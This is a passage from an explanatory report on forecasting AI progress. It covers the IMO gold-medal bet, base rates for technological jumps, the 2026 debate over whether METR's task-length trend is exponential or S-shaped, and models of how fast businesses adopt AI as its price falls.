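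In the same year, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) answered a similar question in a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% |
| Christiano | 8% |
| Specialists | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% |

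In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

In 2022, forecasters had no series of AI scores at the contest to extrapolate, but by 2025 they had a starting point. Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes computer-checkable proofs, had solved four of the six problems in 2024 with the help of a geometry program, although it took days instead of the permitted nine hours. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), four complete solutions would have won gold in three of the previous ten years, and five would have won it in all ten. So if AI had made no progress since 2024, it had about a 30% chance of gold, and if it could solve one more problem, gold was very likely. Just before the contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold.

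The same result would therefore have been a surprise in 2022 but fit the trend by 2025. This counts only slightly in favour of trend extrapolation, because the trend became visible only a year before the event. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in its tournament did no better than a simple extension of current trends across 38 questions, but those questions ranged from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, and many concerned things that change slowly.

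Extrapolation also worked less well for language models, the kind of system that won. Before the contest, the best of them could solve two of the six problems on a comparable American exam. Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that one would solve at least three problems at the Olympiad. It gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either show real creativity or solve the third or sixth problem, traditionally the hardest of each day, but language models did solve the third.

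Luck explains part of this, because the contest had unusually many easier problems. On a difficulty scale that an American coach maintains, the five problems that the models solved scored between 5 and 25, and the sixth scored 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems at 25 or below. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and concludes that the main advance was in reliability. Winning a medal means passing a threshold whose difficulty varies from year to year, so a small improvement in ability can be enough to win gold.

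Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the bet is weak evidence about which of them is right about continuity. Yudkowsky gave gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result should at most double the odds on his view relative to Christiano's. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem, under a rule for choosing it in advance. The rule picked the third problem in 2024 and the sixth in 2025, and the AI systems failed on both. Christiano wrote in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

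Christiano had considered bronze or silver more likely than gold, and AlphaProof did reach the silver standard first, but only a year before AI reached gold. Continuous progress of this kind gives some warning, though it can be much shorter than the word "gradual" suggests.

### From a count to a base rate

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had a large robust jump. The trends cover anything from a few years to several thousand, so a takeoff forecast needs an annual rate. According to AI Impacts, each trend had an average of about 0.001 large robust jumps a year. At that rate, a particular measure of AI would have about a 1% chance of such a jump during a ten-year takeoff.

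The same data can give a much higher figure if jumps are counted per new record instead of per year. About 1.4% of new records were large robust jumps, and a fast-moving field sets records often. If a measure of AI sets thirty new records during the takeoff, the chance of at least one large jump is $1 - 0.986^{30}$, or about a third. If any such jump would break a 90% bound based on a trend, the bound would hold with a probability of 89% under the yearly rate and 59% under the rate per record.

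Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers looked for abrupt cases. AI Impacts acknowledges this and treats its frequencies as loose upper bounds. Nuño Sempere tried to correct for it in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a closer look would confirm a third of them as large and robust. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' share, and he thought even that might be too high. If both rates fall to a quarter of their original values, the chance of a large jump during the takeoff drops to between 0.25% and 10%. This correction is a guess, and it changes the estimate less than the choice between counting years and counting records does.

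Measuring jumps in years creates a bias in the other direction by making leaps in fast-moving fields look small. Nuclear weapons were about 2,400 times as powerful by weight as the best earlier explosive. In a measure that doubles every six months, an overnight leap of that size would equal less than six years of progress, so the investigation wouldn't count it even as a ten-year jump. The smooth records for chess and image recognition therefore don't rule out leaps large enough to matter for takeoff, and a base rate for hundred-year jumps excludes most of those leaps.

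A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI should allow for faster growth afterwards, as well as moving the old trend line forward by a few years. With superconductors, adding the jump to the old trend would have given about 95 K for 1993, but by then researchers had passed 130 K.

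## AI task length: the 2026 dispute over exponential and S-shaped fits

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. This scale is open-ended, so forecasters can check their predictions against it repeatedly, whereas a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad gives them only one date to check. METR's chart of task lengths has become the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the same data fit an S-curve whose inflection point had already passed. Within months, new models provided data to test their curve.

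### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If it has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an estimate. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a logistic regression to the successes and failures:

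$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability of completing a task that takes a person time $t$. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which $p$ is one half, so $\log_2 h = a/b$. METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The dispute is about the curve that describes how horizons grow over the years. The logistic curve in this calculation is a different one, which describes how one model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

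Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply that $b$ is about 0.8, so its odds of success fell by a factor of 2.2 each time the task length doubled. It would have succeeded on about 7% of eight-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

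Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and strengthened the evidence for a speed-up:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
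| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while one of 89 days multiplies it by 17.

### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. METR had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection far in the future.

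A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Around that point, METR's task-length estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July 2025. The fitted ceiling is therefore about three and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for the slowdown. Since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying base model:

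$$h = \gamma_1 B(d)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2 R(d)\bigr]$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $B$ and $R$ are logistic curves for base ability and reasoning, and $R$ applies only to reasoning models. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains from larger models and more data were fading when reasoning arrived, and gains from reasoning will fade in turn. The model's forecast stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

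Their theorem explains how a few S-curves can look like an exponential. The generations of computing hardware were combined by addition, but base ability and reasoning multiply, and when quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The theorem takes $k$ logistic curves of equal steepness whose inflection points are a time $\alpha$ apart. Before the first inflection, every curve is growing exponentially, and the product grows at a rate of $k$. Each time one of the curves levels off, the growth rate falls by about 1. Between the first inflection and the last, the product is roughly

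$$f(x) \approx \exp\!\left[-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right]$$

where $x$ is time, so its growth rate is $k - x/\alpha$. After the last inflection, the product is within a factor of four of its ceiling. With five technologies, the growth rate falls in stages from 5 to 0, and over any short stretch a forecaster could mistake the curve for a steady exponential.

In the theorem, all $k$ technologies grow from the start, including those not yet invented, so the overall growth rate can only fall. In METR's data, it rose in 2024. The fitted two-part model can reproduce that rise because it adds reasoning partway through, with its own steepness. A third technology could raise the growth rate again in the same way. Ge and colleagues accept this, and say the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming, which can't be determined from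 the data.

They also said that they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not "to establish a rigorous forecast", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. A later version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but repeats the disclaimer.

### Minutes or logarithms

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the fitted and measured horizons:

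| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Error in the horizon | 27 |
| Two-part, logistic | Likelihood of the task results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 |
| Two-part, spline | Likelihood of the task results | 512 |
| Two-part, exponential | Likelihood of the task results | 2,875 |

The single logistic curve looks far better than METR's exponential, but it is the only curve in the table that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising the error they used to rank the curves. METR's exponential minimises a different error, and it has two adjustable parameters where the logistic has three. Ge and colleagues also measured every error on the data they had used for fitting, so the ranking doesn't measure how well the curves forecast. They acknowledge that the comparison "is not fair".

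The choice between fitting in minutes and fitting in logarithms also determines which models most affect the curve. METR originally estimated a task length of 5.4 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In minutes, a curve that predicts twice the GPT-4 figure has a squared error of 29 for that model, while a curve that misses the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max figure by 10% has a squared error of 299. In logarithms, the squared error for GPT-4 is about fifty times the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

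Only four of the 15 models had horizons above an hour, and all four came out between April and November 2025. A curve fitted to the horizons in minutes depends mostly on these four. Over those seven months the horizon rose from 94 to 173 minutes, less than one doubling. Over so small a rise, an exponential and the middle of an S-curve both look nearly straight.

Fitting the logarithm of the time horizon suits these data better than fitting the horizon in minutes, because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. A fit in minutes gives the most weight to the least certain measurements. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) says its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. The 95% interval was 2.5 to 10 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

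### What later models did

The ceiling of three and a half hours was in doubt before the paper came out. Seven weeks earlier, in December 2025, METR had published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That was above the ceiling, although the 95% interval, from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, included it.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end exceeded the ceiling. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and noted that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

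METR then added much longer tasks and published the new results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

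The next table compares that result with simple forecasts a reader could have made in early 2026. Both exponential forecasts start from METR's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 5.3 hours in November 2025.

| Forecast for November 2026 | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of the logistic curve | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 17 hours |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 37 hours |
| Reported | About 40 hours |

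The logistic ceiling was too low by a factor of about 11, and the seven-month trend by a factor of more than two. Ajeya Cotra of METR had allowed for some acceleration in her January forecast. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, and by March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks between the two dates. But that change is unlikely to explain an elevenfold miss, especially as Opus 4.6 had already passed the ceiling on the old tasks. The miss is evidence against this particular ceiling, but progress could still level off eventually. Refitting the curve today would give a higher ceiling that is no more reliable. With data only from the rising part of the curve, small changes in the measurements produce very different ceilings, which is why METR doesn't fit logistic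 curves.

### Curves that agree about the past

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, took the uncertainty about the trend's shape more seriously than either side did. Moss reanalysed METR's results with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. In this model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs, but tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. Moss then modelled AI ability over time with four alternative curves. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic means faster than exponential growth, a power law can mean faster or slower growth, and a saturating curve has a ceiling.

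All four fitted the data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for future horizons:

| Curve | One month | 125 years | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | 46 months |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | 29 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | 25 months |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The 125-year horizon comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which uses it as a possible threshold for AI that can fully automate coding. The dates in the table are averages, each with large uncertainty. For the quadratic, the 95% range for reaching the 125-year horizon runs from July 2028 to March 2032.

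The dispute over a ceiling concerns the slowest plausible curve, so it doesn't settle the minimum length of takeoff, which depends on the fastest. Even if Ge and colleagues had shown that a plateau was quite likely, a fast takeoff would have remained possible. Ruling it out would require excluding the curves that accelerate, and METR's data can't do that. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and the data barely changed the range of dates Moss had assumed at the outset.

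A METR researcher replied that an exponential or a slightly faster power law should fit better if older models, going back to 2019, were included. Moss added them and still found little difference in fit between the curves. The longer record had a visible kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 2024, which none of the smooth curves matched well.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested directly for such a change of pace, using four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index that combines many benchmarks, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the early data, forecast the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Ge and colleagues had too few models to run this kind of test, called a hindcast.

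Progress on three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

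None of Epoch AI's eight curves flattens, so its test could detect acceleration but not an approaching ceiling. Epoch AI agrees with Ge and colleagues that reasoning models changed the trend, but disagrees about how to extend it. Epoch AI's best fit has reasoning models improving at a constant rate, while Ge and colleagues fit the same improvement with an S-curve.

A slowdown is plausible for a reason that doesn't depend on curve fitting. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever worked when a model attempted problems. While this training uses a small share of a developer's computing power, the developer can expand it much faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, therefore expected the trend to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computation.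 A doubling time of 3.6 months still means growth of about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not clearly begun by November. AI's own contribution to research may also be offsetting any slowdown. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold* (2026) reports METR's estimate that benchmark progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, though the cause is uncertain.

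### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees that every exponential must eventually flatten. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he objects to assuming that it will flatten just when someone is analysing it. He points to forecasters who repeatedly made premature predictions that falling birth rates and the growth of solar power would level off. People who understand what drives a trend can use that knowledge to estimate when it will end. For people who don't, he proposes Lindy's law, under which a process should be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

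The reasoning treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life. If a trend has lasted $T$ years and the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between its start and its end, then

$$P(\text{it ends within } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{s}{T+s}$$

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so $T$ is 7. The chance that the era ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and the median time remaining is seven years. This formula corresponds to a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities that range over many scales. Alexander says he doesn't know what it would mean for AI progress to follow one.

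The 22% depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, which METR's and Epoch AI's results both suggest was in 2024. Starting there gives $T = 2$ and a 50% chance of another change within two years. The rule also doesn't predict whether progress will speed up or slow down. AI progress sped up at the last change, so a forecaster can't treat either figure as the probability of a slowdown.

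Past trends show that Lindy's law can be an unreliable guide when nobody understands the cause of a trend. When the air-speed record made its last gain in 1976, after seventy years of growth, the law would have given only a 1.4% chance that growth would end within a year. The world energy shares had followed their curves for 114 years when Marchetti and Nakicenovic extended them, shortly before the shares stopped following them. Both examples are trends that failed, so they don't show how often the law is wrong. But people don't extrapolate trends at random moments. They are more likely to do so once a trend has become long and impressive.

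Alexander's argument works best as a reply to the claim that AI must be near its ceiling because exponentials always end. That claim needs evidence about the ceiling's height or date, which the general shape of S-curves doesn't provide. The rule is too imprecise to help much with forecasting. For $T = 7$, its central 90% range for the remaining life of the trend runs from about four months to 133 years.

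### Few long tasks, and little judgment

The measurements become less certain as the horizon grows. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. A statistician who works with METR wrote in a reply to Moss that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

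When there are few tasks of a given length, one or two extra successes can greatly change a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* pointed this out in 2025, when the range of task lengths that mattered most for the leading models contained only 14 tasks. Many were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning problems, which developers were deliberately training their models to solve. The horizon could therefore rise quickly through gains on those kinds of task, without similar improvement elsewhere.

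These problems affect the height of the points more than the slope of the line. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's calculation while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, because it would then understate the length of those tasks by more than the others. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

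The disagreement widens when the required success rate is above 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR originally reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss's model gives 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length but only 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen one, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. The statistician's own Bayesian model put recent models' 80% horizons at about twice METR's figures, partly because it separated tasks with measured times from those with estimated times. Moss's linear forecast reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty and in October 2030 for randomly chosen ones.

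The gap is bigger when the work can't be checked automatically. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

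In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work, and argued that the gap between them is large and growing. At 80% success, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for matching models. Naam had to infer METR-style horizons from Epoch AI's index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Critics also suggested that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

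The consequences for takeoff depend on whether the gap between the benchmark and real work stays constant. If it does, ability on real work would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half but grow just as fast, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. METR's studies of other fields support something like this, as they found similar exponential trends at different levels. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026. If that continues, AI will take longer to become capable of all cognitive work than METR's chart suggests, because that includes the work on which it is improving slowly. However, four months of data from one company is weak evidence for such an important difference.

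### Whether the scale creates the exponential

METR's method doesn't force horizons to grow exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the fitting procedure doesn't use release dates, so the chart could have shown any pattern. But the exponential does depend on measuring ability in hours. In METR's regression, the horizon is $h = 2^{a/b}$, where $a$ represents ability. If $b$ is the same for every model and $a$ rises by the same amount each year, then $h$ multiplies by the same factor each year, which is exponential growth.

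A simple model shows how far apart the two descriptions can be. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model completes each one with probability $q$, and any mistake ruins the result. The model then has an even chance of finishing a task of $n = \ln(0.5)/\ln(q)$ steps:

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

The success rate is near 100% and barely rises, while the task length grows tenfold with each row. If $q$ follows a logistic curve, its odds grow exponentially, and once $q$ is near 100%, $n$ is about 0.69 times those odds. The same progress then follows an S-curve in accuracy and an exponential in task length, so an S-curve on one scale doesn't imply a ceiling on the other. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and others that makes a similar point about diminishing gains in accuracy. The model is too simple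 to predict actual horizons, because real agents can notice and correct their mistakes.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and tested it by predicting performance on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Their two models did better than the straight line on all 12 scoring measures. The curve is close to straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes takes far less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

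This changes the estimates mainly for models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were in the flat region, but the overall trend remains. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$). Ability measured this way rose steadily, with no sign of the plateau that Ge and colleagues had found in horizons measured in minutes.

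That analysis covers tasks of up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should follow the same line. If difficulty barely rose between tasks of a week and tasks of several months, a small gain in ability would lengthen the horizon enormously. If it rose steeply there, the horizon could stall even while ability kept improving at the same rate.

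## How fast firms and workers take up AI

A model's benchmark score doesn't show whether anybody uses it at work. Firms and workers take up a technology at their own pace, and Fisher and Pry designed their curve to describe this process. The rate of adoption has to be estimated separately, and for AI it might be possible to estimate it from the falling price.

### From falling prices to an S-curve

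Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, modelled buyers who choose between work done by AI and work done by people. Let $p$ be the price of AI work relative to human work. The elasticity of substitution, $s$, measures how readily buyers switch. With $s = 2$, a 1% fall in $p$ raises the ratio of AI work to human work that they buy by about 2%. If $s$ is constant, then

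$$\frac{A}{H} = K\,p^{-s}$$

where $A$ and $H$ are the quantities of AI and human work, and $K$ is the ratio that buyers would choose at equal prices. Multiplying both sides by $p$ turns quantities into spending. If $f$ is AI's share of spending and its price falls exponentially, $p = p_0e^{-gt}$, taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = \text{constant} + (s-1)\,g\,t$$

This is Fisher and Pry's straight line with $k = (s-1)g$, so the takeover time is $4.4/((s-1)g)$. If $s$ is 2 and the price falls tenfold a year, $g$ is 2.3 and the takeover time is about 1.9 years. If the price instead falls 20% a year, $g$ is 0.22 and the takeover time is about 20 years, roughly as long as organic insecticides took to replace inorganic ones.

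As AI gets cheaper, its share of spending rises only if $s$ is greater than 1. If $s$ is exactly 1, halving the price doubles the quantity people buy, so their spending on AI stays the same. If $s$ is below 1, the share falls.

In an earlier paper, *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025), AI's share of the work grows faster than its share of spending, because its log-odds rise at $sg$ instead of $(s-1)g$. With $s = 1.2$ and a tenfold yearly fall in price, AI would take over the work in 1.6 years but the spending in 9.5, so it could be doing most of the work in a market while earning a small part of the revenue.

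The same paper replaces the time trend with an experience curve, so the log-odds of adoption rise linearly with the logarithm of cumulative production. A surge in production would then speed up adoption as well as cut costs.

### How fast AI gets cheaper

The most recent price data come from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about \$0.30 each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for \$0.0004 each.

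That is an extreme case. On average, the price of a given score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of a given level of performance is falling 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI, which also published Roodman and Bye's work, had earlier found that the price of matching GPT-4 on science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that prices for other milestones fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) both put the yearly fall at 5- to 10-fold. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall, since AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

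The table applies the takeover formula to several of these rates.

| Yearly fall in price | $s = 1.2$ | $s = 1.5$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (average for a fixed score) | 8.6 years | 3.4 years | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 4.7-fold (two years after a score is first reached) | 14 years | 5.7 years | 2.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.49-fold (chips alone) | 55 years | 22 years | 11 years | 5.5 years |
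| 1.25-fold (20% a year) | 98 years | 39 years | 20 years | 9.8 years |

The elasticity matters as much as the price, and nobody has a good measurement of it for AI.

### Why two years is unrealistic

The shortest times in the table are based on the assumption that the price of AI is the whole cost of doing a job with it. Usually people also have to prepare the data, connect the model to other software and check the output. If the model accounted for 20% of the cost of a job and people for the other 80%, making the model free would cut the cost of the job by only 20%. With $s = 2$, a market share of 10% would then rise to about 12% and stop. Narayanan and Pace also note in a footnote that AI and people do much AI work together, so the fall in AI's price may overstate the fall in the cost of the task.

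Benchmark scores also measure useful work imperfectly. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. And many buyers move to newer models rather than pay less for last year's performance. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models has risen.

The formula also assumes that buyers respond to a price immediately and that $s$ never changes. Narayanan and Pace list reasons why $s$ might start low, including existing contracts, established relationships, regulation and the cost of finding out what the new product can do. Some of these fade with time. The formula also holds the price of human work fixed, but competition might lower wages, which would slow the change in relative prices.

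In their later model, $s$ rises with the logarithm of the computing power behind AI. With the illustrative values they suggest, $s$ starts at zero and rises by 0.05 a year, reaching 1 after 20 years. AI's share of spending shrinks for roughly the first ten years, then recovers as the effect of the rising $s$ outweighs that of the falling price. By the time $s$ reaches 1, AI is so cheap that a small further rise in $s$ greatly increases its share. If the price has fallen tenfold every year and AI's share is 10% at that point, the share will reach 90% within two more years.

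The estimate of a 20-year wait isn't credible, because it comes from a rough guess about computing power that ignores better hardware and rising investment. Including the fivefold yearly growth in training computation that Epoch AI reports would cut the wait to under eight years. But the shape of the curve is still a problem for anyone who extrapolates from early adoption, because adoption can be slow for a long time and then finish very abruptly.

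### Fitting the line to the Census survey

The best adoption series comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The figure jumped to about 18%, largely because the question now covered more kinds of use.

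A fit therefore has to use readings from only one side of the wording change. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports AI use by 17.3% of all businesses for 3–16 November 2025 and 24.6% for 21 September–4 October 2026. It compares the two directly and starts a separate line where the Bureau reworded the question. The chart in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) also treats the surveys after the November change as a single series. Willison adds that the Bureau has come into conflict with a September 2026 executive order on "super intelligence", so forecasters should check the wording again before adding later readings.

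Between those two surveys, 0.88 years apart, the log-odds rose from −1.56 to −1.12. That gives a $k$ of 0.50 a year and a takeover time of 8.7 years, if every business eventually adopts AI. The older wording gives nearly the same takeover time, between 8 and 9 years. Combining the first reading under the old wording with the latest under the new would give 6.3 years, because the fit would count the change in wording as adoption.

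Not every business has to adopt AI, and a lower ceiling changes the forecast:

| Ceiling | Takeover time | Halfway to ceiling | Share in autumn 2027 | Share in autumn 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2 years | August 2025 | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | 6.4 years | October 2026 | 33% | 48% |
| 75% | 8.0 years | January 2028 | 34% | 66% |
| 100% | 8.7 years | December 2028 | 35% | 80% |

Takeover time here means the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. All four curves fit both readings exactly. Another year of data could rule out a ceiling of 30%, but would barely help distinguish the other three. The lowest ceiling gives the fastest takeover because the curve has less far to rise, so a forecaster who lowers the ceiling out of caution gets a shorter minimum time. The takeover time is also sensitive to small errors in the readings. With a ceiling of 100%, moving the two readings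 by one percentage point in opposite directions gives a takeover time as short as 6.8 years or as long as 12, depending on which reading goes up.

The 100% line passes through about 21% in mid-May 2026, close to the figure in a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, which TechInformed reports as just over 21% of businesses using AI in the second quarter. This is a modest check on the fit because it tests the line only between its two ends. Businesses' own expectations were about as accurate, since over 20% expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months. In 2023, however, they were too optimistic, expecting use to grow by more than a quarter in six months when it grew by 14%.

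### What counts as use

The Census survey counts a business as an AI user if it has used AI for any business function in the past two weeks. That includes both a shop whose owner asked a chatbot to write one advertisement and a bank that has automated half its paperwork. Small businesses make up most of the count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

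Surveys of people give different levels again. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it.

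To see how much the definition matters, suppose each measure follows a logistic curve at the Census pace of 0.50 a year, with a ceiling of 100%.

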